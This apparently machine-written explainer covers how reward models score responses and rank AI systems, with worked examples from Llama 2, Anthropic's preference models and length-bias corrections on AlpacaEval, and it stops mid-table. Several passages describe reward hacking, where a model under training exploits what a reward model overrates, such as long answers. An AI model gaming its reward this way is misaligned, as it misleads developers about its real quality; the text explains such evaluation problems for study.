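# Ranking AI systems with trained reward models

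## How a reward model's scores become a ranking of systems

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers built reward models as tools for training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe in three steps: teach a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

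A trained reward model can score any text, including responses from systems other than the language model it helped to train. Researchers have therefore also used reward models to rank AI systems, where a "system" is any model or pipeline that produces the outputs. They keep the reward model fixed, use it to score each system's responses to the same prompts, and order the systems by their scores. Whether this ranking matches the one people would give depends a good deal on what the scores mean, which in turn depends on how the reward model learned to assign them.

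### Learning from pairs

The training data consist of triples: a prompt x, a response that an annotator preferred, and a response that the annotator rejected. To get from such choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden positive strength p and sets the chance that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

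P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The chance of winning thus depends only on the gap between the two scores. Training looks for the reward model that makes the annotators' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimising, over all the pairs, the average of the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected)).

If the network scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one, σ(2) is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes them strongly toward the reverse order. The network is usually a language model with a small added linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. Lambert and *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) both describe this design.

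Annotators only choose the better of two responses, so the scale of a reward model's scores depends on how the network happens to train. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, a study of automatic judges as rankers of chatbots, scored the same responses with eight reward models. The narrowest range of scores was about −0.1 to 0.4, and the widest was about −3000 to 5000. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the model's other scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same point in terms of probability, explaining that the difference between two scores predicts a preference but a single score is not a probability.

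### Other ways to use a reward model, and other ways to rank

Unlike training, ranking never feeds the scores back into the systems. A language model under training can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. To detect this, researchers often use a second reward model only for evaluation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained language models against small reward models and then evaluated them with a larger one, reporting both its average score and the share of prompts on which the trained model outscored its starting point. Because the larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the small ones and might share their errors, they also used a general language model as a judge.

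The last of these, an LLM judge, is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade a response or choose between two. It is the closest alternative to a reward model, and the two are easy to confuse because both replace people with a network. But an LLM judge works from a written prompt, and its verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt or the order in which the two responses appear. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists both among the known faults of such judges. A reward model takes no grading instructions and scores one response at a time, so neither fault can arise in that form. Both methods are meant to approximate human voting, which is slow and requires either money or a large crowd of volunteers.

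A reward model has two modest advantages. It needs little compute, because it processes each response once and generates no text. Gera and colleagues had 63 systems answer 500 prompts, producing about 32,000 responses, which is a lot for paid annotators to read but not for a reward model to score. The model also gives the same response the same score each time, apart from small numerical differences. This means it repeats its mistakes, whereas a new group of people might make different ones.

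A reward model produces practically no ties. Gera and colleagues observed that LLM judges scoring from 0 to 100 keep returning to a few values, so many comparisons end level, whereas reward scores are continuous. The lack of ties does not show finer judgement. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot express "equally good", a limitation that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists first, and a difference in the third decimal place will break a tie whether or not any person could tell the two responses apart.

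### From scores to an order

To rank systems, an evaluator chooses a set of prompts and collects one response to each prompt from every system. The evaluator then runs the reward model on every prompt-response pair, which gives a table of scores with a row for each prompt and a column for each system. Finally, the evaluator reduces each column to one number and sorts the systems by that number.

There are several ways to reduce the table of scores to one figure per system. The simplest is to take each system's mean score across the prompts. The win rate ignores the size of the scores and instead measures the share of other systems' responses that a system's response outscores on each prompt, averaged over the prompts. The third method treats every comparison of two scores on a prompt as a match and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the matches, with one strength per system. Reward modelling uses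 the same formula for a different purpose. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) distinguishes its use in an arena, where the model estimates one number for each player, from its use in reward modelling, where a single network must supply a number for every possible prompt and response.

When every system has answered every prompt and no scores tie, Gera and colleagues note, the Bradley-Terry fit and the win rate give similar rankings. The mean is another matter. Take two systems, A and B, and five prompts:

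| Prompt | Score of A | Score of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| Mean | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 |

System A scores higher than system B on four of the five prompts, so its win rate is 80% and a Bradley-Terry fit estimates its strength at four times B's. But B's mean score is 0.4 higher because of the one prompt it wins. Both rankings come from the same reward model and the same ten responses.

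Which is right? Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, argue for counting wins. The mean, they point out, lets a few extreme prompts overturn the rest. To trust it over a Bradley-Terry fit is to believe that the better system does worse on most of the test, and anyone who believes that should repair the test or the metric. The choice mattered in practice: across 296 real evaluations of language systems, the methods disagreed about the best system in about 30%. (Most of the metrics there measured word overlap with a reference text, so the figure does not carry over directly to reward models. Gera and colleagues found no significant effect of the aggregation method on the accuracy of their LLM judges.)

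The argument is strong if A's low score on the fifth prompt is a reward model error, but weaker if A's fifth answer really was dreadful. Peyrard and colleagues take "better" to mean "wins more often", and Gera and colleagues say they use the same definition. But someone choosing a system for medical questions may care more about a rare disastrous answer than about four narrow wins.

A third reading uses the training formula to convert each score gap into a prediction of how often people would prefer A. A gap of 0.5 converts to 62% of the time, and a gap of −4.0 to 2%. The average over the five prompts is almost exactly 50%, so the two systems are tied. This reading works only if the gaps match real human preferences, and the gaps of a reward model with scores in the thousands plainly do not.

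### The constant that training cannot see

The mean has a further weakness. Take any reward model r and add to its scores an amount C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x).

The gap between two responses to the same prompt is then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + C(x) − r(x, y₂) − C(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The constant cancels. The loss depends only on such gaps, so r and r′ have exactly the same loss on any set of preference data, however large. Eisenstein and colleagues call the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined for this reason. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, treats reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. So if a reward model scores every answer to a cookery question near 5 and every answer to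 a tax question near −3, the cookery answers aren't necessarily better.

C(x) affects the difference between two systems' mean scores when they answered different prompts. If A and B answered the same prompts, the average of C(x) is the same in both means and cancels out. In the example, adding 10 to both scores on the fifth prompt leaves B ahead by 0.4 in the mean, and A still wins 80% of the prompts. But if A had answered only the first four prompts and B only the last four, B's lead would be 0.5 with the original scores and 3.0 with the shifted ones, and the training data do not determine which set of scores is correct. Mean reward scores from two papers with different test prompts are therefore not comparable, even when both papers used the same reward model.

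Ranking systems by their median score instead of their mean is unreliable even when they share the same prompts. In the table, B's median is 2.0 and A's is 1.5. After the shift on prompt five, A's median rises to 2.5 and B's stays at 2.0, so the order flips. Peyrard and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. When they mixed types of test item that differed only by an added offset, the median began to produce wrong rankings, but the Bradley-Terry fit did not.

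Some reward models avoid this problem. If developers train one on ratings of single responses, such as labels for toxicity or factual accuracy, the data determine the level of its scores. Eisenstein and colleagues kept the usual loss but added a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero. With an ordinary off-the-shelf reward model, the safe course is to compare systems only on shared prompts.

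### Checking the order against human votes

The usual standard for chatbots is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, sees the answers of two anonymous chatbots and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry fit. Not every pair of chatbots has been compared, so a plain win rate would overrate a system that has faced only weak opponents. The fit adjusts for opponents' strength, provided that a chain of comparisons connects every system to every other. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a check for this connection before fitting.

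People often call the results Elo ratings, after the chess rating system, which Peyrard and colleagues class as a variant of Bradley-Terry. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so A's four wins to one in the example would correspond to a lead of about 241 points. The scale's zero point is arbitrary because, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains, adding the same amount to every system's score changes no predicted result.

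Researchers who compare a reward model with Arena usually compare only the two finished rankings. The public vote data that Gera and colleagues used contained the chatbots' names and the votes, but not the prompts or answers. Their reward models scored answers to a different set of prompts, which other researchers had designed to resemble Arena's. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the reward model and the voters agreed about any particular answer.

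Two statistics measure the agreement. Kendall's tau goes through every pair of systems and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Spearman's rho works from the distance d between a system's places in the two rankings. For n systems without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Both run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Neither depends on the size of the scores, which is convenient when one set is in Elo points and the other in arbitrary reward units. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) recommends Spearman's version partly for this reason.

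If people rank four systems A, B, C, D and a reward model ranks them B, A, C, D, one of the six pairs is out of order. Kendall's tau is then 0.67 and Spearman's rho is 0.80. Because the two measures can give different values for the same rankings, it is worth checking which one a paper reports.

A high tau can also hide a bad error. If a reward model ranks twenty systems just as people do, except that it moves the worst system to the top, 19 of the 190 pairs are in the wrong order and tau is still 0.80. Someone using this ranking to find the best system would pick the one people ranked last.

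### Accuracy on pairs and accuracy on systems

Developers mostly test reward models on pairs of responses for which the better one is known, counting how often the reward model scores it higher. RewardBench, a widely used test of this kind, has 2,985 such pairs. The reward model with the best accuracy may not be the best one for ranking systems, because accuracy counts errors without regard to which system's responses they favor.

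Suppose people prefer A to B on 60% of prompts. Let a be the chance that the reward model wrongly reverses a win for A, and b the chance that it wrongly reverses a win for B. Then A's share of wins according to the reward model is

0.6 × (1 − a) + 0.4 × b.

If system A deserves to beat system B on 60% of prompts, a reward model that errs 40% of the time in either direction gives A 52% of the wins. A's lead is much too small, but the order is right. Any error rate below one half, if it is the same in both directions, shrinks the gap between two systems without reversing it. Unequal error rates can reverse it. A reward model that never errs when B deserves to win but reverses one in five of A's wins gives A only 48%, so it wrongly ranks B first, even though its accuracy is 88% and the first model's is 60%.

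Errors that affect both systems evenly cancel only over enough prompts. With 500 independent prompts, the poor reward model would put A ahead only about four times in five. With 5,000, it would almost always do so. With the lopsided reward model, more prompts only make the wrong order more certain.

Gera and colleagues compared how accurately judges score single responses with how accurately they rank systems, and found that the better judge of single responses is not always the better ranker. *Judging the Judges* (2024) tested automatic judges on a task where people largely agree about the right answers. Some judges that agreed with humans much less than the best judges did, including a simple check for matching words, still ranked the competing models about as well. *Favi-Score* (2024) proposes a measure of how far a metric's errors favour one system over another, and found some favouritism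 in every metric it tested. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, warn that one source of favouritism in model judges is a preference for their own output.

A reward model's errors are likely to favor some systems over others. A system's answers tend to share certain traits, and a reward model that overrates one of those traits will do so on prompt after prompt. Length is the standard example. If a reward model scores answers higher for being longer, as Huang and colleagues describe, a long-winded system benefits on nearly every prompt.

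A test on familiar data also doesn't show how a reward model will treat unfamiliar systems. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size that differed only in their random seeds and the data samples those seeds selected. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, models of the same size usually had accuracies within about a percentage point of one another on a given task. But when two models from separate pretraining runs each picked the best of the same sixteen responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

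## Llama 2: a developer's own reward model as judge against ChatGPT

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chatbots with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta had trained reward models to improve the chatbots, and it used the same models to compare them, first with their own earlier versions and then with OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also reports judgments by GPT-4 and human raters, so readers can compare how the system fares when its own maker has trained the judge with how it fares under other judges.

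### One reward model for helpfulness, one for safety

Meta trained two reward models because helpfulness and safety can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb might help the person who asked for them, and a single model would have to learn when to reward an answer over a refusal. To collect training data, Meta asked annotators to write a prompt, read two responses from different model variants and choose the better one. The annotators also rated how much better it was on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons this way and added a similar amount of public preference data.

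The grades entered the training through a margin m in the usual loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected) − m).

In one variant, the margin m was 3 when one response was significantly better and 0 when it was negligibly better. With a margin of 3, a preferred response that scores 3 points above the other incurs the same loss as a tie would without the margin, so training pushes the two scores further apart. The margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy on clear-cut pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%. It also drove the scores towards two extremes, and the gap between two scores no longer converts directly into a probability of preference.

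On held-out comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with Meta's annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 64.5%. These figures are low partly because the two responses in many pairs were nearly equal in quality. The helpfulness model's accuracy was 80.7% when annotators found one response significantly better and 54.7% when they could hardly choose. GPT-4, prompted to pick the better response, agreed with the annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs.

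Meta's reward models predicted the preferences of Meta's annotators better than GPT-4 did. But the test pairs came from Llama 2-Chat, and Touvron and colleagues state that the reward models were meant to learn preferences about that chatbot's outputs, not about the outputs of models in general. High accuracy on those pairs is weak evidence of how the reward models would score an answer from ChatGPT.

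### Choosing between versions

Meta wanted to use the reward score of a single response as a measure of its quality, although the loss constrains only the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. To test whether this was reasonable, Touvron and colleagues had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale and compared the ratings with the average reward scores. They found the scores well calibrated with the ratings for both helpfulness and safety, so the arbitrary offsets between prompts apparently did not overwhelm the averages. However, the check pooled the answers and did not test whether a Llama 2-Chat answer and a ChatGPT answer with the same human rating would earn the same score, which a fair comparison of the two chatbots requires.

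The first use of the scores, choosing among Meta's own models, was less demanding. Meta trained five successive versions of the chatbot with human feedback, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, and had several candidates at each stage. The team first compared the candidates by their scores from the latest reward models, which was faster and cheaper than asking people, and had people evaluate only the major versions. For the next round of annotation, it used responses from both the new version and the previous one, so the annotators' ordinary choices also compared the two versions on new prompts.

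If a reward model favours Llama 2-Chat's general style, that does little harm here, because all the candidates share the style and the advantage cancels. Other problems remain. RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at composing rhyming lines in poems, which the team discovered by examining outputs. An average over a broad set of prompts can rise while one skill declines. (Meta dealt with the problem by training later versions on the best responses from all previous versions, where it had used only the most recent.)

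Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the chatbot's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on, so Meta collected new preferences and retrained the reward models as the chatbot improved. Retraining keeps the reward models accurate, but scores from early and late reward models are not on the same scale. To track progress over several versions of the chatbot, an evaluator has to rescore all of them with one reward model.

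### The contest with ChatGPT

Meta then used its reward models to compare successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT. It repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, randomly swapping the order of the two answers, and ran a separate human evaluation of the finished chatbot.

| Judge | Prompts | Result for Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | 1,586 for safety, 584 for helpfulness | Win rate above 50% on both after RLHF-V3 |
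| GPT-4 | The same validation prompts | Win rate above 60% for the latest version, a smaller lead than with the reward models |
| People, three per prompt | 1,917 single-turn, 2,256 multi-turn | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses (70B model) |

Excluding ties, people preferred Llama 2-Chat in about 53% of cases. People, the reward models and GPT-4 therefore all put it ahead, but by very different amounts. Touvron and colleagues had expected the reward models to give it a larger lead than GPT-4 did, and they warn that their reward "can arguably be biased in favor of Llama 2-Chat".

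There are good reasons to think Meta's reward models were biased towards Llama 2-Chat. They had learned from annotators who followed Meta's guidelines, which ChatGPT's developers had no reason to follow. Llama 2-Chat had also been trained against these reward models, which can inflate scores through reward hacking. A third reason is more speculative. Meta built each reward model from a checkpoint of the chatbot so that both would have the same knowledge, arguing that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour made-up facts. Meta's reward models and ChatGPT were not matched in this way.

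Errors that affect both systems evenly shrink a lead, so they cannot explain why the reward models gave Llama 2-Chat a larger lead than the human raters did. Bias towards Meta's own model probably does not explain the whole difference either, since GPT-4, which Meta did not train, also gave Llama 2-Chat more than 60%. The validation prompts may have suited Llama 2-Chat. Most of them concerned safety, whereas the human raters saw different prompts and answered a single question, which response was better while also being safe and honest.

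The results from the reward models and GPT-4 are easier to compare because both judged the same prompts. But GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of ChatGPT, since both are OpenAI models. If GPT-4 has some preference for answers like its own, part of the gap between its results and the reward models' is due to bias against Llama 2-Chat. Touvron and colleagues claim only that GPT-4 should be more neutral than their own model.

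The human result depended partly on the system prompt. In the main evaluation, Meta gave ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat, which told it to be helpful, respectful and honest. When Meta removed the prompt from ChatGPT and asked people again, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%. That 8-point change is more than twice Llama 2-Chat's lead in the main evaluation. Agreement between raters was also at the low end of the range for this pair of chatbots, as one would expect when two systems are close. Human raters can also share a developer's standards. Touvron and colleagues caution that the content standards in a separate human evaluation of safety were probably biased towards Llama 2-Chat.

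A reader in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that Llama 2-Chat was about as good as the ChatGPT version Meta tested, at least on prompts like Meta's. The reward models' win rate alone would have suggested a clearer win than the human votes supported.

### A second reward model as an alarm

To guard against reward hacking, Meta also scored the chatbot with a more general reward model that it had trained on diverse public preference datasets. If the in-house scores kept rising while the general model's scores stalled or fell, the chatbot might be exploiting a quirk of the in-house models. Touvron and colleagues report that they had not yet seen such a divergence and suggest that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it.

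The check can detect weaknesses that only the in-house reward models have, but not those the general model shares. If both overrate long answers, for example, both scores will rise as the chatbot becomes wordier, and the check will miss the problem. Shared weaknesses are quite likely here, because Meta had also trained its own reward models partly on public preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues had the same worry about their larger evaluation model.

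A bias towards Llama 2-Chat that was present from the start would also go undetected. If the in-house reward model added half a point to every answer in Llama 2-Chat's style, every version's score would rise equally. The trend across versions would look normal, but each version would have an undeserved advantage over ChatGPT. To detect this, Meta would have had to compare human and reward-model judgments on the same pairs of Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT answers.

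The check may also have found no problem because the general model was too insensitive to detect one. Touvron and colleagues do not report how accurate that model was. One public reward model they did test, from the Open Assistant project, agreed with Meta's annotators on only 53.8% of the helpfulness pairs, barely better than chance. A check model that weak could miss real changes in quality, or its scores could shift for reasons unrelated to quality.

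### Anthropic's test of scores against Elo ratings

Anthropic had tested the link between reward scores and human votes more directly a year earlier. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call their reward models "preference models" and give a formula for converting a score gap into an Elo gap. It follows from setting the two expressions for the odds of winning equal:

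e^(score gap) = 10^(Elo gap / 400), so Elo gap = (400 / ln 10) × score gap ≈ 174 × score gap.

A system whose responses score one point higher should therefore lead by 174 Elo points and win about 73% of votes. Checking this prediction is a much stricter test than comparing rankings, because the reward model has to predict the size of each lead.

On held-out pairs of responses, reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. But their predictions were inaccurate for the systems that Anthropic had trained with them. Crowdworkers chatted with snapshots of the assistant from different points in its training and chose between their responses. The assistant's Elo ratings improved substantially, but they did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute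 a significant part of the mismatch to distributional shift, meaning that the reward model was applied to a different kind of data than it was trained on.

They also ran a test that needed no new votes. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One guided the assistant's training, and the other only scored the results. The two gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores on average. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

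This test is a cleaner version of Meta's check. The two reward models were trained on different comparisons of the same kind, so different annotation guidelines are unlikely to explain a gap between their scores. The similarity also weakens the test, because both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers and, as Bai and colleagues concede, the two models may fail in the same ways. If the second model's scores are also partly inflated, the gap understates the inflation in the first model's scores.

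### Who judges in recent papers

In some papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers train with a reward model but use another judge for the final comparison. *Reward Auditor* (2025) compares language models trained against different reward models, using GPT-5 to choose between their responses to 100 prompts. An outside judge makes sense here because either reward model would probably favour the language model it had trained. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) also trains with a reward model, but uses chat and creative-writing benchmarks for the comparison with Meta's larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

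*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a wider range of judges to evaluate a small language model trained to write fiction. It reports separate Elo ratings and win rates from GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek V3.2. Three professional annotators also compared 500 pairs of responses each, and 70.5% of the time they preferred the trained model's story to the original model's.

These are research papers, though, not developers' reports on their own flagship models. They don't show whether companies still publish comparisons like the one between Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, with the developer's own reward model as judge, or how much companies privately rely on reward scores when choosing which version to release.

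## Length: eight reward models rank 184 language models

Meta and Anthropic tried their reward models on a few systems, most of them their own. Huang and colleagues used reward models that other groups had published to rank 184 language models. They wanted to know how much such a ranking depends on answer length, and whether they could remove the effect of length afterwards without retraining anything.

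The answers came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions like those users typed into the demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. AlpacaEval publishes the answers of every system on its leaderboard, about 150,000 for these 184, so Huang and colleagues only had to score them. GPT-4 Turbo normally supplies the baseline answers and judges every other system's answers against them. They kept the baseline but replaced the judge with a reward model. They took σ(r − r_b) as the chance that people would prefer a system's answer, where r is the reward model's score for that answer and r_b is its score for the baseline's answer. They averaged this chance over the 805 instructions to get the system's win rate, then ranked the systems by win rate.

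The scale of a reward model's scores affects how much a narrow win counts. The reward model Eurus-RM-7b gives scores from about −1000 to 1000. With gaps that large, nearly every chance of winning comes out as 0 or 1, and the win rate is simply a count of wins. With a reward model whose scores lie between −4 and 4, a narrow win earns only a little more than half a point.

### Training on length alone

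Earlier work gave reason to suspect length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models against reward models from three preference datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared answers to open questions; Stack, which uses upvotes on technical answers; and RLCD, a set of dialogues with machine-generated preferences. They then repeated the training with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length, and the models improved by about the same amount.

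| Dataset | Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

Language models imitating human annotators decided the winners, so their bias toward long answers may explain part of the result. It can't explain all of it, because length alone didn't produce the same wins when Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model. For WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those from length-only training but won only 48% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that length-only training, in which a penalty kept the model close to its starting point, led it to write more descriptive answers.

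The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference in 56% of the WebGPT pairs, 60% of the Stack pairs and 63% of the RLCD pairs. The trained reward models favoured length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, their scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. This is probably because most pairs are hard to learn from, so the easy ones dominate the training, and in most of those the longer answer is preferred.

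Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones did not reliably fix length bias. On WebGPT, it eliminated the correlation between length and reward but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. These results make correcting scores afterward attractive, since anyone can apply the correction to a reward model someone else trained.

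### Gameability

Huang and colleagues started with the ten best Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard of August 2024. They tested how much each one favoured length with a measure from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). A system answers the same instructions three times, once normally, once as concisely as possible and once in as much detail as possible. If the three win rates differ widely, the metric is "gameable", because a developer could climb the leaderboard by adding one sentence to the prompt. Gameability is the spread of the three win rates relative to their size, averaged over several systems (Huang and colleagues used five).

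Length can have a large effect on a judge's preferences. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare its normal answers with answers it wrote when asked to be concise or detailed. The concise answers won 22.9% of the comparisons, and the detailed ones won 64.3%.

The ten reward models' gameability ranged from 15.3% for Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM to 37.8% for Eurus-RM-7b. GPT-4 as a judge had a gameability of 27.9% without a correction for length, which Huang and colleagues call AlpacaEval 1, and 11.0% with the correction designed by Dubois and colleagues, which they call AlpacaEval 2. (The caption of their chart swaps these two figures. The chart's labels are correct and fit the drop from about 25% to 10% that Dubois and colleagues measured.) Six of the ten reward models were easier to game than uncorrected GPT-4.

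A separate test of length bias, with only 17 examples, gave similar results. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM got 14 right and Mistral-RM-for-RAFT got none. Across the ten reward models, accuracy on this test had a rank correlation of −0.88 with gameability.

However, gameability can partly reflect good judgment. A system that has to be brief may leave out something the user needed, and a good judge should then mark it down. The ideal gameability is probably somewhat above zero, but nobody has established by how much.

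For the main experiment, Huang and colleagues excluded Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM and internlm2-20b-reward, neither of which had a severe length bias, and used the other eight reward models. In a separate test on RewardBench, the correction helped strongly biased reward models more than weakly biased ones, so the gains for these eight are probably larger than they would be for a typical reward model.

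### Subtracting the typical score

The correction rests on the assumption that each score is a sum of two parts:

score = quality + b(length),

where b is an unknown function of the answer's length in characters. If long and short answers are equally good on average, then any tendency of the scores to rise with length must come from b. The evaluator can therefore estimate b by finding the typical score at each length, and then subtract it.

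A simple version takes the average score of all answers of about the same length. Huang and colleagues' preferred version is locally weighted regression, a standard way of drawing a smooth curve through a cloud of points. Huang and colleagues give the procedure step by step. For an answer of a given length, it selects the third of all answers that are closest in length. Each of these gets the weight

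(1 − (d/D)³)³,

where d is its difference in length from the answer in question and D is the largest such difference in the group. Answers of nearly the same length count almost fully, and those at the edge count for nothing. The procedure then fits a straight line of score against length to the weighted answers and reads off its value at the given length. To keep a few odd scores from bending the curve, it refits the line three times, giving less weight to answers far from the curve and none to those more than six times the median distance away.

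Suppose a reward model gives a long answer 2.3 and a short answer 1.9, and the typical scores at those two lengths are 2.0 and 1.2. The long answer is ahead by 0.4. But the typical scores already differ by 0.8, so the corrected margin is

0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4,

and the short answer wins. The long answer is 0.3 better than usual for its length and the short one is 0.7 better. In terms of predicted preference, the long answer's chance of winning falls from 60% to 40%.

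A common alternative is a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character. If the two answers have 2,000 and 1,200 characters, the penalty also turns the margin into −0.4, but only because the typical score in this example rises by exactly 0.001 per character. If all the scores were multiplied by 100, the longer answer would lead by 40 points. The penalty would reduce that lead only to 39.2, while the regression would turn it into −40. If the original scores were divided by 10 instead, the penalty would turn a lead of 0.04 into a deficit of 0.76, and the shorter answer would nearly always win.

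Both failures occurred in the experiment. The penalty left the gameability of Eurus-RM-7b, whose scores range widely, unchanged at 37.8%. For internlm2-7b-reward, whose scores span only a few points, it reduced the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's August 2024 ranking from 0.905 to 0.641. The same penalty had worked fairly well on RewardBench, where the two answers in a pair tend to be closer in length. An evaluator could choose a suitable penalty for each reward model and each set of answers, but the regression makes that unnecessary.

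The regression corrects 300,000 scores in about 30 seconds on one ordinary processor. On RewardBench, a few hundred scored answers were enough to get most of the benefit. Huang and colleagues also applied it to Markdown formatting by replacing length with a count of headers, lists and bold passages.

### AlpacaEval's regression

Dubois and colleagues had a different way of removing length, which they designed for GPT-4's verdicts. They ask what the win rate would have been if the system's answers had been as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they model the chance that system m beats the baseline b on instruction x as

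σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x ).

The first difference, θ_m − θ_b, represents the difference in general quality between the two systems. Δ is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function flattens out, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The coefficient φ_m describes how strongly length affects the verdicts on this system. In the last term, d_x represents the difficulty of the instruction. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting chances to get the length-controlled win rate.

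GPT-4 Turbo's win rate in the test of brief and detailed answers then varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. On the leaderboard, an older version of GPT-4 whose answers averaged 1,140 characters rose 20 places. Open models trained on human or machine preferences, whose answers often exceeded 2,000 characters, fell the most.

The formula requires knowing which system wrote each answer, so it cannot correct a collection of scored responses that lacks this information. Huang and colleagues' method uses only scores and lengths. Knowing the system helps with ranking, however, because the quality term can preserve a system's general superiority, and φ_m depends on how the verdicts vary with length from one instruction to the next. Dubois and colleagues also fit each system separately, so adding a new one leaves the published win rates unchanged. Huang and colleagues fit one curve to all the answers,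 so a batch of new systems with long, poor answers would lower the curve for long answers and could reverse the order of two systems already in the ranking.

Length control can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the formula attributed the losses to shortness. Restricting the size of φ_m lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate. The length-controlled rate can also shift without any attempt to cheat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the length it was told to aim for.

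### Agreement with human votes

Huang and colleagues compared their rankings with three Chatbot Arena rankings: one from February 2024, one from August 2024 with more systems, and the August ranking statistically adjusted for length. The table shows each reward model's gameability and its Spearman correlation with each ranking, before and after the locally weighted correction.

| Reward model | Gameability | Arena, February | Arena, August | August, adjusted for length |
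|---|---|---|---|---|
| internlm2-7b-reward | 21.2% → 9.0% | 0.929 → 0.940 | 0.905 → 0.882 | 0.898 → 0.907 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 24.4% → 9.0% | 0.880 → 0.971 | 0.911 → 0.933 | 0.872 → 0.957 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 30.0% → 10.1% | 0.870 → 0.970 | 0.906 → 0.951 | 0.869 → 0.961 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7b | 31.4% → 10.6% | 0.850 → 0.952 | 0.868 → 0.822 | 0.843 → 0.868 |
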